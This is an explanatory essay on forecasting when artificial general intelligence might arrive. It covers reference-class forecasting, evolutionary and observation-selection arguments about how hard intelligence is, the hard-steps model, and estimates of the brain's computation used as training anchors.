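# Forecasting artificial general intelligence from a single known example: the reference-class problem

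## What a reference class is, and why general intelligence offers only one case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when such a system might arrive. People who forecast unfamiliar events usually begin by asking how often similar events have happened. That question is hard to answer for AGI because humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and evolution produced them. There is no agreed case of anyone building a general intelligence, although some people hold that the strongest current AI models already qualify. This is a severe form of the reference-class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory that also arises in ordinary matters such as car insurance.

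### One driver, several rates

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate how likely a new customer, an 18-year-old American woman, is to be the driver in a fatal crash. It cannot observe that probability directly, so it has to use the crash rates of groups of drivers she belongs to, and she belongs to several. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, gives the following rates for the year to March 2017 in *Fatality Facts 2023* (2025).

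| Group she belongs to | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| All drivers | 1.8 |
| Women | 1.3 |
| Drivers aged 16–19 | 4.8 |
| Women aged 16–19 | 3.3 |

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. An insurer estimating a teenage woman's risk of a fatal crash could use the rate for women aged 16–19, which comes from 1,003 involvements in fatal crashes over about 30.7 billion miles of driving. It could also class her as a woman, which makes her look safer than the average driver, or as a teenager, which makes her look more than twice as dangerous. The rates for all drivers, women, teenagers and teenage women are all correct, but they give different estimates for the same driver.

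A base rate often serves as a prior, the probability someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. The insurer might start from 3.3, put a monitoring device in the car, and revise the figure after a month of careful or reckless driving. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. The inside view instead uses the details of the case itself, such as the driver's habits, her car, and the roads she uses.

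The insurer can't settle the matter by using the class that resembles her most, because a class can always be made narrower. Weast notes in *Teenagers* that crash risk is particularly high in the first months after a teenager gets a licence, so the insurer might look only at newly licensed women of 18, then only at those who drive old cars at night. Each cut leaves fewer drivers who are more like her, until the class contains only her and has no record. The estimate also depends on which outcome the insurer counts. Per mile driven, drivers aged 16–19 have about three times the fatal crash rate of drivers aged 20 and over, but more than four times the rate of police-reported crashes of all severities.

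The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). To find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a reference class, but an event belongs to many classes, and they give it different probabilities. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for the insurer, who would get 3.3 from the table. It does not help when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with newly licensed women and women who drive at night, and it requires that someone has the statistics. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), there is in general no way to identify a unique class from finite data, and the choice of class can change the estimate dramatically.

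The same problem arises in medicine. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actor Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have described her differently and arrived at a different number. Höltgen holds that every probability, even that of a dice roll, depends in this way on how the forecaster describes the case. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that versions of all the main interpretations of probability have this problem, and that the versions that avoid it are uninformative. In practice, insurers and doctors manage well enough because they have thousands of cases and can check whether their rates are accurate.

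### How the method works for construction projects

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team pressed on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

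Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky set out the remedy in 1979. Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned it into reference-class forecasting, a procedure for public works. The forecaster chooses a class of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, compiles their outcomes into a distribution, and finds the new project's place in it. To forecast cost overruns in transport, Flyvbjerg used classes of 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels.

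The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering consultants Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In the reference class of rail projects, half had overrun their budgets by no more than 40%, and four fifths by no more than 57%. Arup used these percentages to adjust the estimate, so it did not have to predict what would go wrong. It multiplied £255 million by 1.40, giving £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and by 1.57, giving £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the tram was at an earlier stage of planning than the projects behind the percentages.

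This was a new line for Edinburgh, but plenty of other cities had built trams. Flyvbjerg considers the outside view most useful for projects like this, which are unfamiliar to their planners but have been done elsewhere. He grants that the right class is harder to find for new technologies, and that a method based on precedent may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method's results were favourable on the whole, with exceptions. In one construction study, the method beat its rivals only where the new project closely resembled the class. A long study of a Danish public megaproject found no improvement in the estimates. Another study, of 52 projects, ran into the insurer's dilemma, since matching projects on more properties raised accuracy but shrank the classes and made the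 results less reliable. Some critics add that a record of past projects captures the risks people already know about but leaves out surprises nobody has thought to list. These limits apply even though the method has dozens or hundreds of finished, broadly similar cases to draw on.

### What AGI lacks

Discussions of AGI often confuse two counts. The first is the number of general intelligences known to exist, which is one, because the world's roughly eight billion humans share a single evolutionary history and so are a single case for this purpose. The second is the number of times anyone has built a general intelligence, and the agreed figure is zero. AGI forecasts concern the second count. The class that would correspond to Flyvbjerg's railways is completed projects to construct a general intelligence, and it has no agreed member. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General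 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, accordingly call AGI unprecedented and consider historical analogies of limited value.

The human case shows that matter can be arranged to produce general intelligence, but we can't infer from it when an artificial version will be built. Birds similarly showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but although people had watched them throughout history, they could not have worked out from this that the first aeroplane would fly in 1903.

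A base rate is the number of successes divided by the number of opportunities, so it can't be calculated from a single success. Humans are one success, but nobody knows on how many planets, or in how many lineages, evolution had a comparable opportunity and did not produce general intelligence. Without those failures, it is impossible to estimate how often general intelligence arises or how hard it is to produce. Forecasting a date would also require knowing how fast engineers are overcoming whatever makes it difficult, which the human case can't show because evolution did not work by engineering.

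Even with a denominator, we could learn very little from one case. Suppose a forecaster has no initial opinion about how often an outcome occurs and treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If 138 of 172 cases are successes, about the share of Flyvbjerg's road projects that overran by no more than 32%, the forecaster can be 95% confident that the true frequency is between roughly 74% and 85%. If there is only one case and it is a success, the probability that the true frequency lies below any value *x* is *x*², and the 95% range runs from 16% to 99%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Even that range is too generous for the human case, because the calculation assumes a random draw, and only a world that contains general intelligence has anyone in it to count cases (an observation selection effect).

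People still tend to give single cases a great deal of weight. In an experiment described in *The outside view*, participants decided whether to choose a medical treatment with a stated efficacy of 30%. Only 7% chose it when the figure came with a story about a patient who did badly, compared with 78% when the story was about a patient who did well.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argues that the outside view would be far more effective if the world had already been through many AGI "takeoffs", the bursts of progress that might follow the first such system. He was answering the claim that a lack of precedents makes the outside view more necessary, since there is nothing else to go on. He complains that "outside view" has come to cover trend lines, deference to experts and plain suspicion of strange ideas, which gives them the good reputation of reference-class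 forecasting without its data. He prefers the word "analogy" for a comparison with few cases and loose similarity. Some readers replied that the broad usage still marks a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. They may be right, but Kokotajlo is still right that the evidence in favour of reference classes comes from large, close-fitting ones and does not carry over to a class with one member.

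Nuclear fusion poses a similar problem for forecasters. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so they can't estimate the cost of one from completed plants. In a review, Cantarelli and colleagues report a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. Forecasters of AGI do much the same, and they also have to make the awkward choice of which shared property should count. They can reasonably treat the resulting base rate as a prior and then adjust it. In one simulation covered by the review, a forecast that combined a reference class with a model of the project had a smaller error than either alone. But the reliability of the prior depends on how closely the cases in the chosen class resemble AGI.

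### The target changes the forecast

People broadly agree on what fusion power would be, but they define AGI in different ways, and their forecasts vary with the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Other definitions require a machine to match a typical worker, or the best human experts in nearly every field.

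AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers for two milestones. The median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they describe as machines outperforming humans at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later. The gap is odd, because a machine that outperformed people at every task ought to be able to do every job, and Sarma and colleagues cite it as an example of how framing affects the answers. A survey a year earlier had put the two milestones at 2060 and 2164, so both dates were earlier in the 2023 survey but still decades apart.

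The definition also influences which comparison looks natural. Some forecasters ask about "transformative AI", originally defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and this sends them to economic history. A forecaster whose target is a machine with the abilities of a human mind is more likely to begin with brains, or with the record of difficult research programmes. Between them, forecasters have tried these comparisons:

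- human evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence;
- the human brain, as a yardstick for the amount of computation AGI needs;
- ambitious research goals, including the decades of unsuccessful attempts at AGI itself;
- past economic and technological transitions, from farming to electricity;
- earlier forecasts about AI and how they turned out;
- the trend of AI's own performance, which needs no outside comparison.

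## Human evolution as the single case: what it shows about difficulty

Natural selection has no foresight. It preserves random changes that help organisms survive and reproduce, and over roughly four billion years this was enough to produce human intelligence. Several writers have argued that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds had shown to be possible. Moravec thought the existing examples of intelligence showed that intelligent machines are possible and should also give people "great confidence" of matching them "in short order".

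The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes a more cautious version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He reasons that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, people should be able to do it much faster by using theirs. He expects them to succeed "before long", by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster stops them or they choose not to try. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

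### From evolution to engineers in five lines

Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine of the same level.
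4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Premise 1 is secure. Shulman and Bostrom also grant premise 4, although this is a large concession for a forecaster, because "before too long" could mean twenty years or three hundred. The remaining claims are that intelligence was not hard to evolve and that engineers can, without much difficulty, match whatever evolution did.

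The claim about engineers (premise 3) has decent support. Natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It favours cleverness only where the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as a brain that needs more energy and a slower childhood, and much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and start again. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but that people have managed. He treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper bound on the difficulty engineers will face.

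The bound holds only if foresight speeds up the search for intelligence in particular, and the speed-up may differ from problem to problem. Evolution also had enormous populations and hundreds of millions of years, which engineers lack. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to rest on evidence about engineers, which the evolutionary record does not contain. They add that someone with enough of this confidence would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. The argument therefore matters most to people who think that AI researchers could soon solve a moderately hard problem but not an extremely hard one. Those people need to know which kind of problem intelligence is, so their conclusion depends on premise 2.

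### A success that every observer sees

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar, so we can fairly conclude that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it on the one planet we have examined. We can't draw the same conclusion about intelligence, because every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens nearly everywhere or almost nowhere. This is the observation selection effect mentioned earlier as a reason not to treat the human case as a random draw.

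Shulman and Bostrom set out two scenarios. In one, simple nervous systems lead by a smooth path to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Suppose that "most" means 90%, and that someone starts out thinking the two scenarios equally likely. To update on the evidence, they should multiply their odds on the first scenario by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first scenario divided by its probability under the second. That ratio depends on what population they take themselves to be sampled from.

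| How the person reasons | Intelligence on 90% of planets with life | Intelligence on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | 90% chance of finding intelligence | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Earth is a random planet with a civilisation | 100% chance | 100% chance | 1 |
| Scenarios with more observers are likelier to begin with | 0.9 civilisations per planet with life | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ civilisations | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

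The top row does not account for selection. It assumes Earth was picked at random from all the planets with life, regardless of what lived there. On this assumption, a single success nearly rules out the scenario in which intelligence is rare, so premise 2 holds.

The middle row is an application of the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that a person should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in their reference class. If the class is evolved civilisations, all of its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, in both scenarios. The evidence is equally probable either way and the odds stay at one to one. (This assumes a universe so large that some civilisations arise even at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as they would in the infinite universe that some cosmological theories describe. In a small universe, rarity would probably mean no observers at all, and the fact that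 there are any would count against it.)

The bottom row adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that, other things being equal, the fact that you exist is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. A universe where intelligence is common contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as one where it is rare, so the assumption multiplies the odds of the first scenario by the same factor. The result is the same as in the top row, so someone who accepts the assumption can take full account of selection and still keep the naive conclusion about Earth.

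### Which observers to count

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two principles with a smaller case, which makes the difference between them easier to see. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

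Under self-sampling, you start at 50% for heads. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but had only a 1% chance if it fell tails. Seeing that your room is one of those ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, or about 99% (100/101). Someone who also accepts self-indication thinks tails is 100 times as likely as heads before seeing the room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so they end at 50%.

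Self-sampling yields 99% only if the reference class includes everyone God might have created. If it includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, all its members are in that position however the coin fell, and the answer goes back to 50%. Shulman and Bostrom mention this in a footnote, but it means that self-sampling does not avoid the reference-class problem. Just as the insurer had to choose a class of drivers, a forecaster has to choose a class of observers to find out what can be learned from the only known case of general intelligence, and the Self-Sampling Assumption does not settle which class to choose. Shulman makes the same point in his slides, where he presents taking Earth as a random planet with a civilisation as one option among several.

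The same principle makes human evolution either worthless or overwhelming as evidence, depending on whether animals such as crows count as observers. Suppose the reference class includes every animal with a mind, and that most planets with life evolve animals. If human-level intelligence is common, a modest share of those minds belong to civilisations. If it arises on 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, almost none do, and finding oneself in a civilisation would be an extraordinary coincidence. The likelihood ratio then returns to roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

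When self-indication is added, this dependence disappears. A wider class gains weight because it contains more observers, but loses exactly as much because our own experiences are a smaller share of it. That is an advantage, but the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is so large that ordinary evidence can't outweigh it. Even if biologists had found the rare scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the other, a believer in self-indication should still, by Shulman and Bostrom's reckoning, bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. It seems wrong to reach such a strong conclusion about biology without any biological evidence. The principle also implies that anyone who assigns any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist.

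Self-indication does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, either. If it evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in the life of their planets, but ours took 4.5 billion years. We also see no sign of other civilisations, and both facts put some limit on how common civilisations like ours can be. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which is far more common than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

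Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but thought that doubts about selection and about the complexity of evolutionary history were enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". He preferred to base his case on the prospect of simulating a brain. That seems right, because the two principles in dispute are both respectable yet differ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and it would be better to have evidence that counts whichever is correct.

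### Abilities that evolved more than once

Because we exist to ask the question, an observation selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors. It does not guarantee that any of them evolved more than once, or outside our ancestry. If an ability evolved independently in several lineages (convergent evolution), as sonar did in bats and toothed whales, the repeats are therefore evidence about how hard it is to evolve.

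The octopus is the best case. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems, remember things, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and pulled a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection.

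These animals are evidence that our ancestors did not need a rare fluke to evolve memory, flexible learning or tool use, since such a fluke would hardly have happened three or four times on one planet. Our confidence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our confidence in each particular way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways should lower the total. Chalmers agrees that observation selection does not undercut the evidence from the octopus, though he adds that the matter is not clear-cut.

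The octopus and other intelligent animals are certainly not independent evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because they all inherited neurons from the same ancestor. By Shulman and Bostrom's account, nervous systems evolved only once. If that step was extremely lucky, the octopus's intelligence is not evidence of how unlikely it was. Animals may also share less obvious inheritances. The eyes of flies, octopuses and people all use light-sensitive proteins and control genes that were already present in their common ancestor, even though their very different designs make them look like a textbook case of convergence. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm may have made later intelligence possible in the same way.

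A second worry is that the octopus's abilities may not scale to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare octopus intelligence with a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but is no use as a starting point for general intelligence. The octopus brain might work on principles that are enough for tasks like opening jars but not for much more. If so, its evolution is only weak evidence about how hard human intelligence was to evolve.

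Nothing else on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution provides no direct evidence about how hard it is to get from the intelligence of crows to that of people. The absence of a rival is weak evidence either way, because the first technological species may usually prevent a second. Humans have become the dominant tool-users and driven many species to extinction, and the other human species are gone. If this pattern is typical, civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets even where the step to human-level intelligence is easy.

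Shulman's slides leave three possibilities, and evidence from other animals can't distinguish between them. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm with neurons. There may be one hard step between the most intelligent animals and us. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and we exist because it was.

### Locks and hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival also suggests that intelligence is rare. Nobody can calculate how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever. The average might be far shorter or far longer than the period for which the Earth is habitable, and Carter saw no reason for the two to be close, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of the Sun. If the average were far shorter, we should expect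 to have appeared early. Shulman similarly argues in his slides that if intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the habitable period, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily. Because we appeared late, Carter concluded that the average is far longer than the time available, which means that intelligence never evolves on most planets like ours and observers exist only on the exceptions.

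Carter supposed that human intelligence depended on a few improbable evolutionary steps. Such a step is called hard if its expected time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated hard steps with a story about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom reproduce. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about the successes. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In Hanson's example of a successful run, they took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took roughly as long as expected. The other three times are nearly equal, although the hardest of those locks takes a hundred times as long on average as the easiest. A lock that took a million years on average would look no different, because you would hear about it only if someone had opened it within the hour.

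The same reasoning applies to evolution, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, which have to happen in order, and that each has a small constant chance per year once the one before it is in place. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. With one step, doubling the time doubles the chance, and with seven it multiplies the chance by 128. Now take only the planets that succeed within their habitable window, of length *T*. The share of them that have succeeded by time *t* is

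(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

The difficulty of the steps affects the chance of success by *t* and by *T* equally, so it cancels out and only the number of steps remains.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and, on the estimate Hanson used, has another 1.1 billion before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through that span. If there was one hard step, 80% of planets that produce intelligent life would do so as early as ours did. With three hard steps the figure would be 51%, with seven it would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%, with twenty about 1%, and with a hundred about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom take this to mean fewer than eight hard steps. That limit is soft, since events with a one in five chance are common, but if the model is right, it rules out hundreds of hard steps.

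The limit also depends on the estimate of how long the Earth has left. Carter assumed a window of ten billion years, which put us near the middle, and allowed one or two steps. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses a later estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion remaining years and also gets one or two. Another post there, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, gives roughly three to nine, with about a billion years left.

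The calculation limits the number of hard steps, not how hard intelligence is to evolve. One step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would pass the test, just as the million-year lock did. The timing therefore rules out the possibility that intelligence needed hundreds of very improbable steps, but not that it needed a single extremely improbable one.

We can infer more about when the hard steps occurred. In the model they tend to be evenly spaced, so two are unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven and the last was the emergence of humans, the chance that the sixth also occurred in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is below 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step in that period. In his slides, Shulman extends this limit, a little less confidently, to the whole period since the first primates.

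The same caution applies to the timing of life's origin. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of the bombardment of the young Earth, which some researchers take as a sign that life starts easily. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) objects that the early date may be "a selection effect, not a rate measurement". If observers can evolve only after several slow steps, and a planet has limited time for them, planets with observers will tend to be those where life began early.

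### Whether there were any hard steps

All of this assumes that Carter was right to look for improbable events. He had considered whether something merely delayed our arrival, but could not think what it might be. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that the history of the Earth offers many possible causes of delay, since the planet was unfit for humans for most of that history.

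They begin with the five steps that earlier writers proposed most often:

- the origin of life;
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen;
- the eukaryotic cell, the complex type found in animals and plants;
- multicellular animals;
- *Homo sapiens*.

These events are on average 0.84 billion years apart. With five hard steps and a 5.6-billion-year window, the model predicts about 0.93 billion years, so the fit is good. It is a little less impressive than it looks, because proponents of hard steps choose them partly for even spacing and discard candidates that cluster.

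The main reason for thinking these events improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first success may have prevented any more, either because an established group filled all the available space or because it changed the planet so that the event could not happen again. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life began. Alternatively, the event may have happened several times and left only one set of survivors. The green parts of plant cells descend from bacteria that a host cell absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired something very similar from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*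 are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know that this second event had happened.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to a series of environmental windows, each of which opened when the planet had changed enough. Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, which rules out eukaryotic cells and animals for roughly the first 52% of the Earth's history. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level to live permanently anywhere. Oxygen has reliably been that high for only about the last 400 million years, which rules us out for the first 91%. On this account, our appearing when we did took no luck, because we could hardly have appeared sooner.

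Mills and colleagues say they "do not claim to have successfully falsified" the hard-steps model. They describe their account as a testable alternative, which is fair. It requires the environmental changes to have been likely in the time available. They argue that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time, but they accept that if it was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones.

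Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the older model but concedes much of the point about geology. In the model, the *m*th of *n* hard steps occurs on average *m*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable window, so a species that appears 0.8 of the way through suggests four steps. Watson adds waiting periods in which the next step can't yet occur. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began, and eukaryotes took a billion or more to transform the planet. With 1.5 billion years of waiting in total, the best estimate falls to between two and three steps. Watson's candidates are photosynthesis, probably the eukaryotic cell, and humans.

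The two papers disagree about the human step, which matters most here. Watson counts it as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues answer that nearly every ingredient of human intelligence exists in some other animal, and that our ancestors may have eliminated their competitors, perhaps including Neanderthals. They also note that an open fire needs about 88% of the present oxygen level. But by their own dating, oxygen reached that level roughly 400 million years ago, when the air became breathable, so it can't explain the wait since then. They mention other possible causes of delay, from nutrients to plate tectonics, but don't show that any of them held back intelligence in particular. Watson's argument is stronger for this period, though his evidence is still a single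 late arrival.

Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson predicts that we will almost certainly find none. Oxygen can also build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. Even a clear result would settle little about AI, because it would concern photosynthesis, not brains.

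### What engineers can take from it

An engineer does not have to repeat all of evolution. Most of the proposed hard steps, from the origin of life to the eukaryotic cell, produced biological machinery that a computer running on mains electricity does not need. Watson could therefore be right that creatures like us are extremely rare in the galaxy even if Moravec is right about machines. If premise 2 is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

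The difficulties that would carry over to building AI are those in the design of brains, and the evidence about these is mildly encouraging. Convergent evolution suggests that getting from the first nervous systems to the crow was not very hard. The timing argument suggests that there has probably been no more than one hard step since the first primates. Shulman and Bostrom claim about as much. They find the case for premise 2 strong under the self-indication assumption and mixed without it, with perhaps moderate support. A serious obstacle could still lie in the neuron itself or in whatever separates us from other clever animals. Engineers can at least study both, because they have living brains to dissect, which evolution did not, and a brain would be no harder to examine if evolution had needed 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to produce it rather than one.

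Engineers could also get stuck in a way that the timing argument can't detect. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but most early designs might be unable to reach human level and might keep better ones from getting started. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those that did, the dates would look normal. Researchers in a field could commit to an unpromising design in the same way, although people are better than natural selection at abandoning one.

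None of this evidence gives a date for AI's arrival. Shulman's slides separate evidence about how hard the remaining problems are from evidence about how good people are at solving them, and evolution bears only on the first. Two forecasters could agree on what octopuses and hard steps show about difficulty and still differ by a century because one expects faster progress from researchers. To get a date, forecasters have to convert difficulty measured in planets and generations into something engineers can buy or build. Shulman and Bostrom tried to do this by estimating how much computation it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, then asking when computers will be able to supply it.

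## The human brain as a yardstick: estimating the computation AGI needs

Forecasters can't tell from a single example, the human brain, how often general intelligence evolves, but they can estimate how much computation the brain performs. They then ask when engineers will have that much computation available. The result doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was to produce the brain.

Measuring the brain's computation shows only that a certain amount is enough for one design, running software that nobody knows how to write. Another design might need far less, and an engineer without the right software might fail even with much more computation than the brain uses.

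The usual unit of computation is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The speed of a brain or computer is the number of operations it performs per second. Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers (parameters) over a great many examples, and the computation it uses is measured as a total number of operations.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom assume that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any one time over a billion years of evolution. Rerunning that evolution in a year would mean simulating it a billion times faster than it happened, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The computation needed for each neuron depends on how much of its chemistry and electrical behaviour the simulation includes, so the estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Each neuron gets ten billion operations per second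 at the top of that range and about one every 17 minutes at the bottom, which looks too low even for a crude model. Over the whole year, the simulation would take between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

The selection effect discussed in the last section could make this figure too low, though it doesn't affect the estimate of the brain's speed. If our ancestors were lucky, one rerun of evolution would probably fail, and success would take enough computation for a great many reruns.

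### How fast a brain computes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of the brain's speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the brain's speed is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

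Earlier forecasters had used estimates like this to predict a date directly. Moravec, whose argument from evolution opened the last section, studied the retina and estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his prediction. But a computer as fast as a brain still has to be trained or programmed, and his calculation left out the resources this requires.

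### Six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered transformative AI in the form of many copies of a single model. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, and she assumed that the model would need ten times as many because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient. To estimate the computation needed for training, she used six biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology.

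| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The brain's speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The brain's speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
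| Long-horizon network | The brain's speed, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

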